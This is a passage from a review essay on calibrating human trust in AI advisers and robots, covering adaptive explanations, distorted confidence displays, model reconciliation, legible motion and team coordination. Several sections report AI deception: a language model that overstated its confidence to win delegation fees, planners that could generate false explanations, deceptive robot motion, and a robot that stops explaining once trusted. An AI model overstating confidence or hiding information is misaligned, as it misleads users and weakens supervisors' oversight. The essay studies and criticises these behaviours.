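Pauses helped only with over-reliance. When laypeople with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation, they relied on it more appropriately. At low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. A pause gives people time to find a fault in an answer, but it gives a sceptic no new reason to accept one. (The message was also untrue, since the assistant did no extra reasoning.)

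### Results with a real language model

The researchers repeated the science questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and 30 people in each group. The model worked through each question ten times. The recommendation was its most common answer, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave that answer. When trust was low, people also saw the reasoning from one of the attempts that gave the recommended answer. When trust was high, they saw the reasoning from an attempt that gave the other answer, if there was one.

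| | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Both kinds of reasons therefore also helped with a real model, at least when laypeople answered science questions. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test pauses with the real model, and they could not recruit enough doctors to repeat the diagnosis task. The real-model version is also more honest than the simulated one, because its counter-reasons reflected actual disagreement among the model's attempts.

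### The difficulty of estimating trust

In all these experiments the assistant knew how much people trusted it because they reported it after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction, using five methods. One took the assistant's accuracy over the last five problems, and another compared its accuracy with the person's. A third kept a running score:

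new score = *r* × (1 if the assistant was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − *r*) × old score

Here *r* sets how quickly old results lose influence on the score. The fourth method weighted this score by the assistant's confidence, and the last was a regression model trained on 45 sessions.

On 30 new sessions, the estimates' correlation with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. They were worse at finding the moments when the assistant should step in. No method had an F1 score above 0.5, where a score of 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. If a person had six moments of high trust in a session, a method scoring 0.5 might flag six moments and be right about three. The assistant would then miss half of the moments that called for counter-reasons and raise needless doubts at three others.

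This is a serious limitation because the benefit depended on good timing, but it does not show that trust is impossible to infer. The running scores and the two accuracy measures leave out whether the person followed the advice, so two people who saw the same successes and failures would get the same running score however differently they reacted. Richer evidence may make trust easier to infer. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) reports that models could use people's body language to predict which robot movements those people would trust more in a shared chemistry task. But the signs that mattered varied from person to person, and an adviser that communicates through text cannot see them.

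Asking users how much they trust a system is the simplest way to find out, and it seems to do little harm. Laypeople who rated their trust after every problem were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who never rated it. Few people would answer the same question thirty times in ordinary use, but a system could ask occasionally.

Even an accurate rating may mean less outside the laboratory, where people often don't find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had so far always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. People who learned the right answers then accepted the helpful chatbot's position 67% of the time and the unhelpful one's 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Srinivasan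 and Thomason's participants always received feedback, so their trust could follow the assistant's real performance.

Fixed thresholds also don't account for whether trust is deserved. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a person who rates their trust at 9 is well calibrated, and regularly giving them counterarguments might only lead them to reject good advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that later systems compare trust with the adviser's actual ability.

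### Warnings triggered by a person's choices

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compared people's trust in a machine with its actual ability without asking them about trust. Their method assumes that a person who hands a task to a machine thinks it will do the task better than they would. If the machine is in fact worse at the task than the person, the system treats this as over-trust and shows a "trust calibration cue", a brief signal to reconsider.

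They tested the cues in an online simulation in which people used a drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could inspect the road image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, while people were right more than 80% of the time in both. A cue appeared in bad weather when someone chose the drone and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. All groups could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability throughout.

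| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in bad weather | Accuracy in bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The indicator alone did not significantly change what people did. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best, perhaps because it referred to the decision people were making. People who saw it were significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than people who saw no cue, but the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. The results exclude 78 of the 194 participants, who flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

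The experiment had no group that received the written warning whatever they chose, so it doesn't show that detecting over-trust was necessary. A clear message whenever the weather turned bad might have worked as well. The method also needs good estimates of how well both the machine and the person will do, which Okamura and Yamada could assume because they had designed the task. And people may leave a task to a machine to save time rather than because they trust it too much. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts how a confidence cue would change the chance that the person relies on the machine, and uses this to decide whether to show one. This avoids having to judge whether the person over-trusts the machine.

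### Deliberately distorted confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, changed the adviser's stated confidence instead of adding reasons or warnings. They asked people to date paintings, recognise cities, detect sarcasm and guess incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its original confidence roughly matched its accuracy. People relied on it too little. On the paintings, they reached 75.5% accuracy with advice that was right 90% of the time.

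The researchers used these data to train a model that predicts whether a person will change their answer after seeing advice, and by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the advice's confidence that would make people's predicted final answers most accurate:

shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

*A* is the real confidence in the recommended answer expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. With α = 1 and β = 0, people see the real confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, a real confidence of 60% is shown as 80%, and 90% is shown as 96%. The recommended answer stays the same.

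Inflated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate, which is consistent with inflated confidence working mainly by making people follow good advice more often.

Inflating the adviser's displayed confidence can also do harm when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement. Someone who is 75% likely to be right should keep their answer when the adviser is 60% sure of a different one, but may switch if the display shows 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues also applied the same distortion to everyone, including people who already trusted the advice too much.

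Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that overconfidence made an AI's advice less helpful in a similar city-recognition task. Their AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when confidence matched accuracy, 7.2 when confidence was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues, Li and colleagues had not tuned the AI's stated confidence to correct for how people use advice. Their AI was also less accurate. Inflated confidence therefore seems to help only under fairly narrow conditions.

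### Whether a system may misstate its confidence

A reasonable argument for distortion is that if a person treats 70% as little better than a coin toss, showing them 80% might leave them with a more accurate belief than showing them the true figure. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare distortion to a nudge, but they accept that it can mislead people and say their method is not ready for practical use.

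One objection is that the correction works only if people don't know about it. Someone who learns that a reported 80% means 60% will discount the figure, and perhaps everything else the system reports. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was over- or underconfident and showed them how it performed. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their results did not improve. A warning like Okamura and Yamada's, however, can work just as well on someone who knows why it appeared.

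Another problem is that many advisers, or the companies that run them, benefit when people rely on them. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analysed an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, even if the agent fails. They proved that honest reporting is not stable in a two-round version of this game. If users believed that every report was honest, they would blame failures on bad luck, so the agent could overstate its confidence without penalty. When the researchers gave a language model this role and told it its true chance of success, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports would suffer most of that loss, because the reports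 no longer contained the information the user needed.

A user who sees an inflated figure can't tell whether the system inflated it to correct their bias or to win their business. A system should therefore not misstate its confidence, even when doing so would improve decisions on average. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is in line with this. It sets high standards of honesty, including "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" (quoted in *Model Integrity and Character*).

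Showing only some of the true reasons can also mislead, since a person with low trust sees only one side. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people that the assistant is modelling their trust. Offering the remaining reasons on request would also help.

A system can also honestly adapt its confidence to the person it is advising. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) showed that confidence can be accurate on average and still lead a sensible person to decide badly. Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 70% chance of having a disease. Of the 50 whom the doctor doubts are ill, 90% have it, and of the 50 whom the doctor thinks are ill, 50% have it. The figure of 70% is correct overall, but to decide well, the doctor would have to be readier to treat the patients who seem less likely to be ill. Calibrating the AI separately for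 each level of the doctor's own confidence solves this, because the AI then shows 90% for the first 50 patients and 50% for the others, which is also accurate and more useful than 70% for everyone.

The measured benefit of this method is small so far. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the same researchers had 703 people guess the colours of cards with an AI's help. Recalibrating the AI in this way made people about 2 percentage points more likely to make the best guess. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) finds that, in theory, people can also learn the best way to use an AI's advice more efficiently when its confidence is perfectly aligned with their own. The method requires people to state their confidence before they see the advice, as Srinivasan and Thomason's participants did on every problem.

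## Explaining actions in light of what the person believes

Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant used how much people trusted it to decide whether to argue for or against its answer. It had no information about which of their beliefs made an answer look wrong. Someone who distrusts a system may be missing one particular fact. A system with a second-order model (an estimate of what the person believes about the system) can look for that fact and state it. It can also move in ways that show what it is about to do.

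### Model reconciliation

Early planning systems explained a plan by showing that it followed from their own model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this a soliloquy in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Such an explanation may help an expert who is debugging the system, but not someone who pictures the task differently. Chakraborti and colleagues propose that the system compare its model with the one it thinks the person holds, and tell the person only the differences that matter.

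A model here consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, preconditions (what must be true before the system can take it) and effects. The system picks the cheapest plan in its own model. That plan looks wrong to the person if their model contains a cheaper one, or if their model implies that the plan will fail. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the person's model that makes the system's best plan the best one there too:

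cost of the plan in the updated model = cost of the cheapest plan in the updated model

Chakraborti and colleagues' example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Before it moves, Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. The tuck action does both. To carry a block to another place, Fetch picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. The person watching doesn't know any of this and thinks Fetch can just pick up the block, move and put it down.

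The two models differ in three places, so Fetch has three true things it could say. If every action costs the same, they have very different results:

| What Fetch tells the person | Plan the person now expects | How Fetch's real plan looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | Tucking is wasted effort |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Sensible |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | It will fail, because Fetch never crouches |
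| Tucking also lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | Tucking is still wasted effort |

The shortest explanation that works is therefore "moving requires a tucked arm". But if the person later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect Fetch to tuck and then crouch, and its plan will look wrong again. If Fetch gives the last two facts together, its plan stays optimal whatever else the person learns about the remaining difference. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation with this property monotonic.

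Their algorithm finds the shortest explanation by starting from the person's model and trying single corrections, then combinations, until the plan is optimal in the corrected model. In four block-stacking problems where the models differed in ten places, the explanation needed only two or three corrections. In logistics problems with five differences, it needed four or five, which is hardly shorter than listing them all. The search also slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. For one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

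These tests measured only computation. The researchers made the "person's" model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. They assumed that the robot knew the person's model exactly and that the person could plan as well as the robot. Real people differ in ways the definition doesn't capture. A problem can have several shortest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some more than others, even though they are equivalent in theory. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), adds that a system with a model of the person must still work out how to use it, given the person's cognitive abilities and preferences.

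A system that guesses wrong about what a person believes will explain something they already know and leave out what puzzles them. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person instead asks questions such as "Why not move without tucking?" and the planner treats each one as an extra constraint on the problem. This relies less on guessing, because the question shows what the person expected.

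People can also correct the system's model of them. In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe adding this feature to SAMI, an agent that introduces students who share interests in an online master's programme. If a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, SAMI may record that they live in Seoul. When the student objects, SAMI traces the mistake to the step that extracted facts from their post, corrects the entry and tells them what it misread.

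Model reconciliation moves the person's model towards the system's, which helps only where the system's model is right. Suppose a robot arm wrongly records that it can grip wine glasses safely. Its explanation would make reaching for the glass look sensible to a person who had good reason to stop it. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting the person dispute an explanation and update the robot's model instead. They also require every correction to the person's model to be true in the robot's model. Without that rule, they point out, a planner could use the same method to search for false explanations that make its plan look good.

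### Movements that reveal a goal

Two partners clearing a table don't have time to discuss every reach. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, studied how a robot can convey its goal through its movement. They separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what a person who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if it lets a person who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

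When possible goals are close together, moving the way people expect conflicts with showing the goal early. People expect a robot to reach straight for an object, since that is the most efficient path. But if two cups are side by side, the first part of a straight path to one is also nearly the most efficient way to begin reaching for the other. The movement rules out the other cup only near the end.

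Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model the observer as someone doing inverse planning. The observer judges each goal by how much of a detour the movement so far would be if that were the goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start.

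Suppose two cups stand 20 cm apart and the robot's hand starts 50 cm in front of the midpoint between them. The observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either cup, and each 5 cm of detour counts as one unit. When the hand is halfway along the straight line to the right-hand cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of 68%. If the hand instead swings out 10 cm further to the right at that point, the probability is 88%, and the whole path is only 7% longer.

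To generate legible movements, Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot start with the expected path and adjust it step by step to raise the average probability the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part. The closer together the objects are, the more the robot exaggerates its movement. With three objects in a row, the best path to the middle one is the expected one, because swinging to either side would suggest the wrong object.

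The mathematics sets no limit on the exaggeration. In some cases with two goals, the score keeps rising as the path gets longer, although a real observer would eventually suspect that the robot was faulty or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost. In user studies for *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), movements became easier to read within the cap, but beyond it people became less confident about what the robot was doing.

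Dragan and Srinivasa also compared legible and predictable movements online, with 432 people who watched a simple dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. Some people stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher the earlier they guessed correctly. Their scores averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two kinds of movement was statistically significant but small.

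Other participants rated how well each movement matched what they had expected. The straight reach matched better for the dot and the human, as the model implied, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would have to go round the other object because its hand was so big, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. The model assumes that the robot knows what an observer counts as efficient, but for an unfamiliar robot this differs from person to person. A legible robot therefore also needs a second-order model, at least of what the person thinks its body can do.

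Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that legible and predictable movements improved performance on a physical task done with a robot and raised people's trust and comfort. The thesis extends the same mathematics to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement best reveals its goal can also calculate which one best hides it.

### Trust as a belief about the system's model

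Explanations and legible movements change what a person believes about a system, but neither method specifies how this affects their trust. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust*, propose a formal link. The person considers several models the system might have and gives each a probability. They also have an idea of how the task should ideally go, and from this they form a "contract", a standard that the system's performance has to meet. Trust depends on how likely they think the system is to meet it:

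P(contract met, in the person's view) = Σ P(contract met | model) × P(model)

The sum runs over all the models the person considers possible. The theory specifies only that trust rises with this probability, so two people with the same probability may give different trust ratings on a questionnaire. Trust is calibrated, meaning at an appropriate level, when the probability equals the system's real chance of meeting the contract.

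Zahedi and colleagues use the example of an office robot that has to make coffee when the coffee powder is on the top shelf. Its supervisor considers four possibilities equally likely. Suppose the contract is to make the coffee about as quickly as the supervisor thinks it should take, and the robot really has a tool for reaching high shelves. With illustrative numbers, two true explanations change the supervisor's trust as follows:

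| Possible model of the robot | Chance of meeting the contract | Supervisor's belief at first | After "I can't reach that shelf unaided" | After "I have a tool for it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can reach the top shelf | 90% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| It can't get any coffee powder | 0% | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| It has a tool for high shelves | 20% | 25% | 33% | 100% |
| It can get coffee powder from another room | 10% | 25% | 33% | 0% |
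| **Trust** | | **30%** | **10%** | **20%** |

The robot's real chance is 20%, so the supervisor trusts it slightly too much at first. The first explanation is true and corrects an error, but it leaves the supervisor trusting the robot too little. Only the second brings their trust to the right level. To calibrate trust, a system therefore has to predict how each explanation will affect all the person's beliefs together.

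A separate rule covers reliance. The person lets the robot act if

P × (value of success) + (1 − P) × (value of failure) > −(cost of refusing)

where P is the probability from the first formula. If success is worth 10, failure −5 and refusing costs 1, the supervisor lets the robot try whenever P is above 27%. At 30% they let it try, although its real chance doesn't justify this. The stakes affect only reliance here, whereas Lee and See made the possibility of harm part of what trust means.

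Unlike the trust-POMDP, the theory gives each contract its own level of trust. But trust can be appropriate for the wrong reasons. A supervisor who thinks the robot has a 22% chance of reaching the shelf unaided and a 78% chance of failing altogether also arrives at 20%. If someone borrowed the robot's tool, its real chance of success would fall to zero, but this supervisor's trust would not change.

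Zahedi and colleagues ran an online study with 42 people to test the central claim that changing people's beliefs about a system changes their trust in it. Participants read about a robot's limitations and saw two or four possible settings. The robot could do its task in only one of them. Participants then learned something that ruled out some of the settings, including the one where the robot could succeed for half of the participants but not for the other half. They answered five questions about trust before and after learning this.

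Trust rose for 20 of the 21 people who got good news and fell for 17 of the 21 who got bad news. The rise was statistically significant but the fall in total trust was not (p = 0.16). However, the analysis seems to have compared the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which makes a change harder to detect. If rises and falls were equally likely, trust would fall for 17 or more of the 21 people only about 0.4% of the time. The bad news clearly lowered ratings of competence, the only question about the task. It did not lower ratings of predictability, probably because a robot that is certain to fail is easy to predict. The study supports the theory's predictions of when trust rises or falls, but it did not test whether the formula gives the right amount of trust, and no participant worked with a robot.

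In *Trust-aware planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) use trust to decide when a robot needs to explain itself. Once the supervisor trusts the robot enough not to monitor it or step in, the robot stops explaining and follows whatever plan is best for the team. This saves effort but withholds information that would help the supervisor notice if the robot no longer deserved that trust.

### A robot that notices a false belief

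In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond better to a robot that takes their false beliefs into account. In an online simulation, each participant saw where a ball and a teddy bear lay in a room that a robot was going to tidy. Fog then covered the room and hid that the toys had swapped places. When the robot asked which object to pick up first, the participant could only go by the old positions, and so sent it to the wrong toy.

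The robot's model tracks the person's belief about where each toy is together with their desire, meaning which toy they want first. After each step, it updates the belief:

new belief in an arrangement ∝ P(what the person observes | that arrangement) × P(that arrangement | the previous one and the robot's action) × old belief

The model then infers belief and desire jointly over the whole episode, so later events can change its estimate of what the person believed earlier. In two example cases, the person wants the ball and the robot reports finding the teddy bear. If the person then sends the robot to the other location, the model infers that they now know about the swap. If they tell the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, the model infers that they still think that toy is the ball, but they may have understood the report and not mind which toy the robot picks up first.

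In the main study, 110 people each worked with one of four versions of the robot:

| What the robot considered | What it did when it reached a toy |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Said someone had moved the toys and asked whether to take this one or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | Said someone had swapped the toys, then took the one it had found |
| Desires only | Said it was picking up the object the person had suggested |
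| Neither | Went to the location the person had not chosen and said it was picking up the object |

The transparency score combined participants' ratings of how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict it and how far it behaved as they expected. Both versions that considered beliefs scored significantly higher than both versions that did not. The two versions that considered beliefs did not differ significantly from each other, so adding desires to beliefs had no clear benefit for transparency.

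Angelopoulos and colleagues had predicted that people would most trust the most transparent robot, which they expected to be the one with the fullest model. Only one pair of groups differed significantly in trust. People trusted the robot that considered only beliefs more than the one that considered neither, both in its performance (p = 0.014) and morally (p = 0.006). After the usual correction for comparing all six pairs of the four groups, only the difference in moral trust would remain significant. Angelopoulos and colleagues write in their discussion that the hypothesis "was not confirmed" and leave the reason open, but in their conclusion they still credit theory of mind with improving trust.

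The result for transparency is firmer, but the robot's model of the person may not have caused it. The robot's lines were scripted, and only the two versions that considered beliefs mentioned the swap. People would probably find any robot clearer if it told them that someone had moved the toys. One of the four questions measuring the robot's apparent theory of mind asked how much the robot had helped people understand changes in the environment, which favours the versions that announced the swap. The fourth version also disregarded the person's choice, which further weakens the comparison with it.

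Every participant had also missed the swap, so the robot never had to work out who held a false belief. A robot with no model of people's beliefs could have given the same message each time. To show that the model helps, an experiment would need to let some participants see the swap and compare a robot that tells only those who missed it with one that tells everyone.

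## Using models of people to coordinate a team

The robot that told people about the swapped toys worked with one person at a time. In a team, members can also hold beliefs that conflict with each other's, often without realising it. A shared mental model is a team's common understanding of its task, roles and situation. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical trauma teams, where shared expectations about roles and procedures help specialists coordinate quickly. It also cites studies in which groups discussed what everyone already knew and neglected facts that only one member had. An AI system that tracks what each member believes could correct a conflicting belief or pass on a missing fact.

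### Finding a conflicting belief

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) tested whether an AI agent could find the team member whose beliefs differed from the others'. Teams of three people searched for victims in a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft, and could leave numbered markers near rooms to inform each other. Two players were told that marker 1 meant a room had no victim and marker 2 meant it had one. The third was told the reverse, and none of them were told that their instructions might differ. A player who misread a marker could walk past a room with a victim inside.

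The agent, ToMCAT, estimates which meaning each player received, which meaning the team has adopted, and whether each player has just seen a victim. It updates these estimates every second from the victims visible on the players' screens and the markers they place. A player who places marker 1 just after seeing a victim is probably using the swapped meaning.

A player may use a marker in a particular way only because the team agreed to, since the players can talk to each other. ToMCAT therefore represents the team's shared meaning separately from each player's own. Suppose people use the marker they think is right 90% of the time, and player 3 marks a victim with a 1. If everyone follows their own instructions, the probability that player 3 has the swapped instructions rises from 33% to 82%. It rises only to 54% if there is a 50% chance that the team has already agreed on one of the two meanings,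 with either equally likely. Once the team has agreed, the difference in instructions no longer matters, and correcting player 3 would only interrupt the search.

Soares and colleagues tested ToMCAT on missions left out of its training, using 52 missions in all. It identified the right player 65% of the time, while guessing would be right 33% of the time. On 12 other missions, ToMCAT was right on five (41%) and human observers on four (33%). Someone guessing at random would get at least five right more than a third of the time. Twelve missions are too few to show whether ToMCAT is better than a human observer.

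Most of ToMCAT's errors came from missions in which players hardly used the markers or invented their own use for them. One player put marker 2 near rooms full of rubble. Because there were no victims nearby, ToMCAT counted this as evidence for the swapped meaning. It also did not use what players said to each other, although a team would probably clear up such confusion by talking.

Soares and colleagues suggest that ToMCAT could correct a player's belief once it has inferred that belief with confidence, which in one mission took about 200 seconds. They did not test such corrections. In their experiment, a message asking all three players to compare instructions would have solved the problem without any inference. Inference is more useful when nobody knows in advance which belief might differ, but ToMCAT can't yet handle that case because its designers built in the fact that exactly one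 player had the swapped meaning.

### Choosing what to tell each member

Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, worked out which message each team member needed, using data from 145 people in 29 teams of five who had tried to solve a fictional art theft by text chat. Each person had one clue that the whole team shared and one that only they had, and all the clues together made the culprit obvious. In most teams, some members could not message each other directly.

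Westby and Riedl paired each person with a simulated agent that saw only the messages this person had sent and received. The agent keeps one set of probabilities over the five suspects for its own person, and another for each teammate they chat with. It combines them to reach an answer:

final probability ∝ own person's probability × (each teammate's probability)^α

α is the weight the agent gives to teammates, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as its own person. Suppose only two suspects are left, and the person gives the first a 60% chance while a teammate gives the same suspect 20%. The agent's answer is 60% if α = 0 and 27% if α = 1. The most accurate version used 0.95. People did worse when they chatted with more teammates, although this gave them access to more clues, whereas the agents did best in the best-connected positions.

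To decide what to pass on, each agent compares its person's probabilities with those it has inferred for each teammate. It then searches the messages its person has sent or received for the one that would bring the teammate's probabilities closest to its person's. For instance, if a teammate still seems to suspect someone the agent's person has ruled out, the agent might forward the clue that ruled that suspect out. If no message would bring the probabilities closer, the agent sends nothing.

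| Who answered | Named the right culprit |
|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 66.2% |
| Agents, with no extra messages | 77.2% |
| Agents, with random extra messages | 79.0% |
| Agents, with chosen extra messages | 82.1% |

These gains come from a simulation in which no person received the extra messages, and the last three figures describe the agents' answers. Choosing the messages added 3.1 percentage points over sending random ones. The gain in a live team could be smaller, because people would have to take in the extra messages, and Westby and Riedl found that people already struggled to take in messages from several teammates. The researchers also coded the content of the chat by hand and tuned the agents on the same data. The rule pulls teammates towards the view of the agent's own person, whether or not that view is correct.

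The agents might also help show which teams need help. For each message, an agent can calculate how much it should surprise the recipient, given what they seem to believe. Successful teams sent surprising messages early and used later ones to settle on an answer. Average surprise over the first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8% of the variation in final scores. This is too little to pick out failing teams reliably, though Westby and Riedl report that the standard test, in which people read emotions from photographs of eyes, explains at most 3%.

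### Whether the system needs to learn from people

A system can also learn to coordinate by practising with partners, without explicitly representing anyone's beliefs. Researchers have disagreed about whether it should practise with imitations of real people. Most of them test this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by putting ingredients in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook, and delivering it in a dish.

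Self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, has produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that it works less well for cooperation because a partner's mistake hurts both players, whereas an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In one example, an agent that expects its partner to choose perfectly aims for a reward of 8, and gets 1 when the partner chooses badly. Agents that practise together can also settle on conventions that no person would guess. In the card game Hanabi, some learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable.

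Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates people's moves, and trained an agent to work with this imitation. They used the other half to build a separate imitation for testing. With the test imitation, their agent scored far more than agents trained by self-play. With real people, it did better in most kitchens, but not always significantly, even though the imitation it had trained with was much worse at predicting real people's moves. An agent that planned its moves was less tolerant of such errors. It did well with an exact model of its partner but could get stuck with an inexact one.

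Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results without imitating people. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each developed its own habits, and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. The earlier copies served as less skilled partners. They trained a new agent to work with all 96 copies. In a study with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than one trained with an imitation of people, and participants preferred it. When it was trained without the earlier copies, its average with an imitation of a person fell from 10.6 deliveries per game to 4.7.

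However, Strouse and colleagues trained the imitation in this comparison on only half of the data from five games per kitchen. Their result shows that varied artificial partners can be better practice than a single imitation of people based on a few games. They did not test a varied set of imitations, which might have worked better still.

The latest work extends the approach without human data. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied artificial partners and kitchens. Seventy-three people then played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. Zhang and colleagues' agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, even though it had never practised in either kitchen and four of the others had. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026),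 language models such as GPT-6 Astra instead write programs that play cooperative games.

Zhang and colleagues' agent also formed a rough model of its partner. During training, it had to predict what the kitchen would look like after each step, which depends partly on what the partner does. Zhang and colleagues could read the partner's skill level from the agent's internal activations, and these readings became more accurate as a game went on. For human partners, the readings loosely matched how much experience people said they had. The agent also acted on this information. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, expecting them to add another. If the partner was unskilled, it tended to use the other pot, so that at least one soup would get finished.

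Designers therefore don't need recordings of people to train a good partner for Overcooked, although estimating a partner's skill seems to help. None of the six agents in Zhang and colleagues' human study had trained on human data, so good recordings might still improve them. The game is also a limited test because both players can see the whole kitchen, so they can't be wrong about where something is, unlike the players with conflicting markers, who were.

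### How far the system trusts its teammates

To divide work, a system needs to estimate which tasks it can leave to each person. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) calls this estimate artificial trust. It has two main parts, competence (whether the person can do a task) and willingness (whether they will). A robot on a search-and-rescue team might use it to take on tasks that a person can't do or would rather avoid.

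Such decisions can change the person's trust. Someone who loses a task because the robot's model predicts they dislike it may conclude that the model rates them as bad at it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues therefore propose an experiment in which the robot presents its plan and the person can change it, but they report no results.

It is also hard to tell whether the estimates are right. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, point out that there is no true value of a person's trustworthiness to check them against. They plan to judge the system's decisions instead by comparing its results with those of systems that always trust people, never trust them or trust them at random.

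Simulated partners avoid this problem because researchers can set exactly how reliable they are. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) used them to test seven language models in 324 scenarios. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, check their work or help them. The prompt gives all the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios. The other models did so in 57% to 82%.

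The weaker models often paid for checks that were not worth the price. A check is worth buying only if it is expected to save more than it costs, so its result must be able to change a later decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would save only 0.046 on average. Across 32 scenarios where it was best not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

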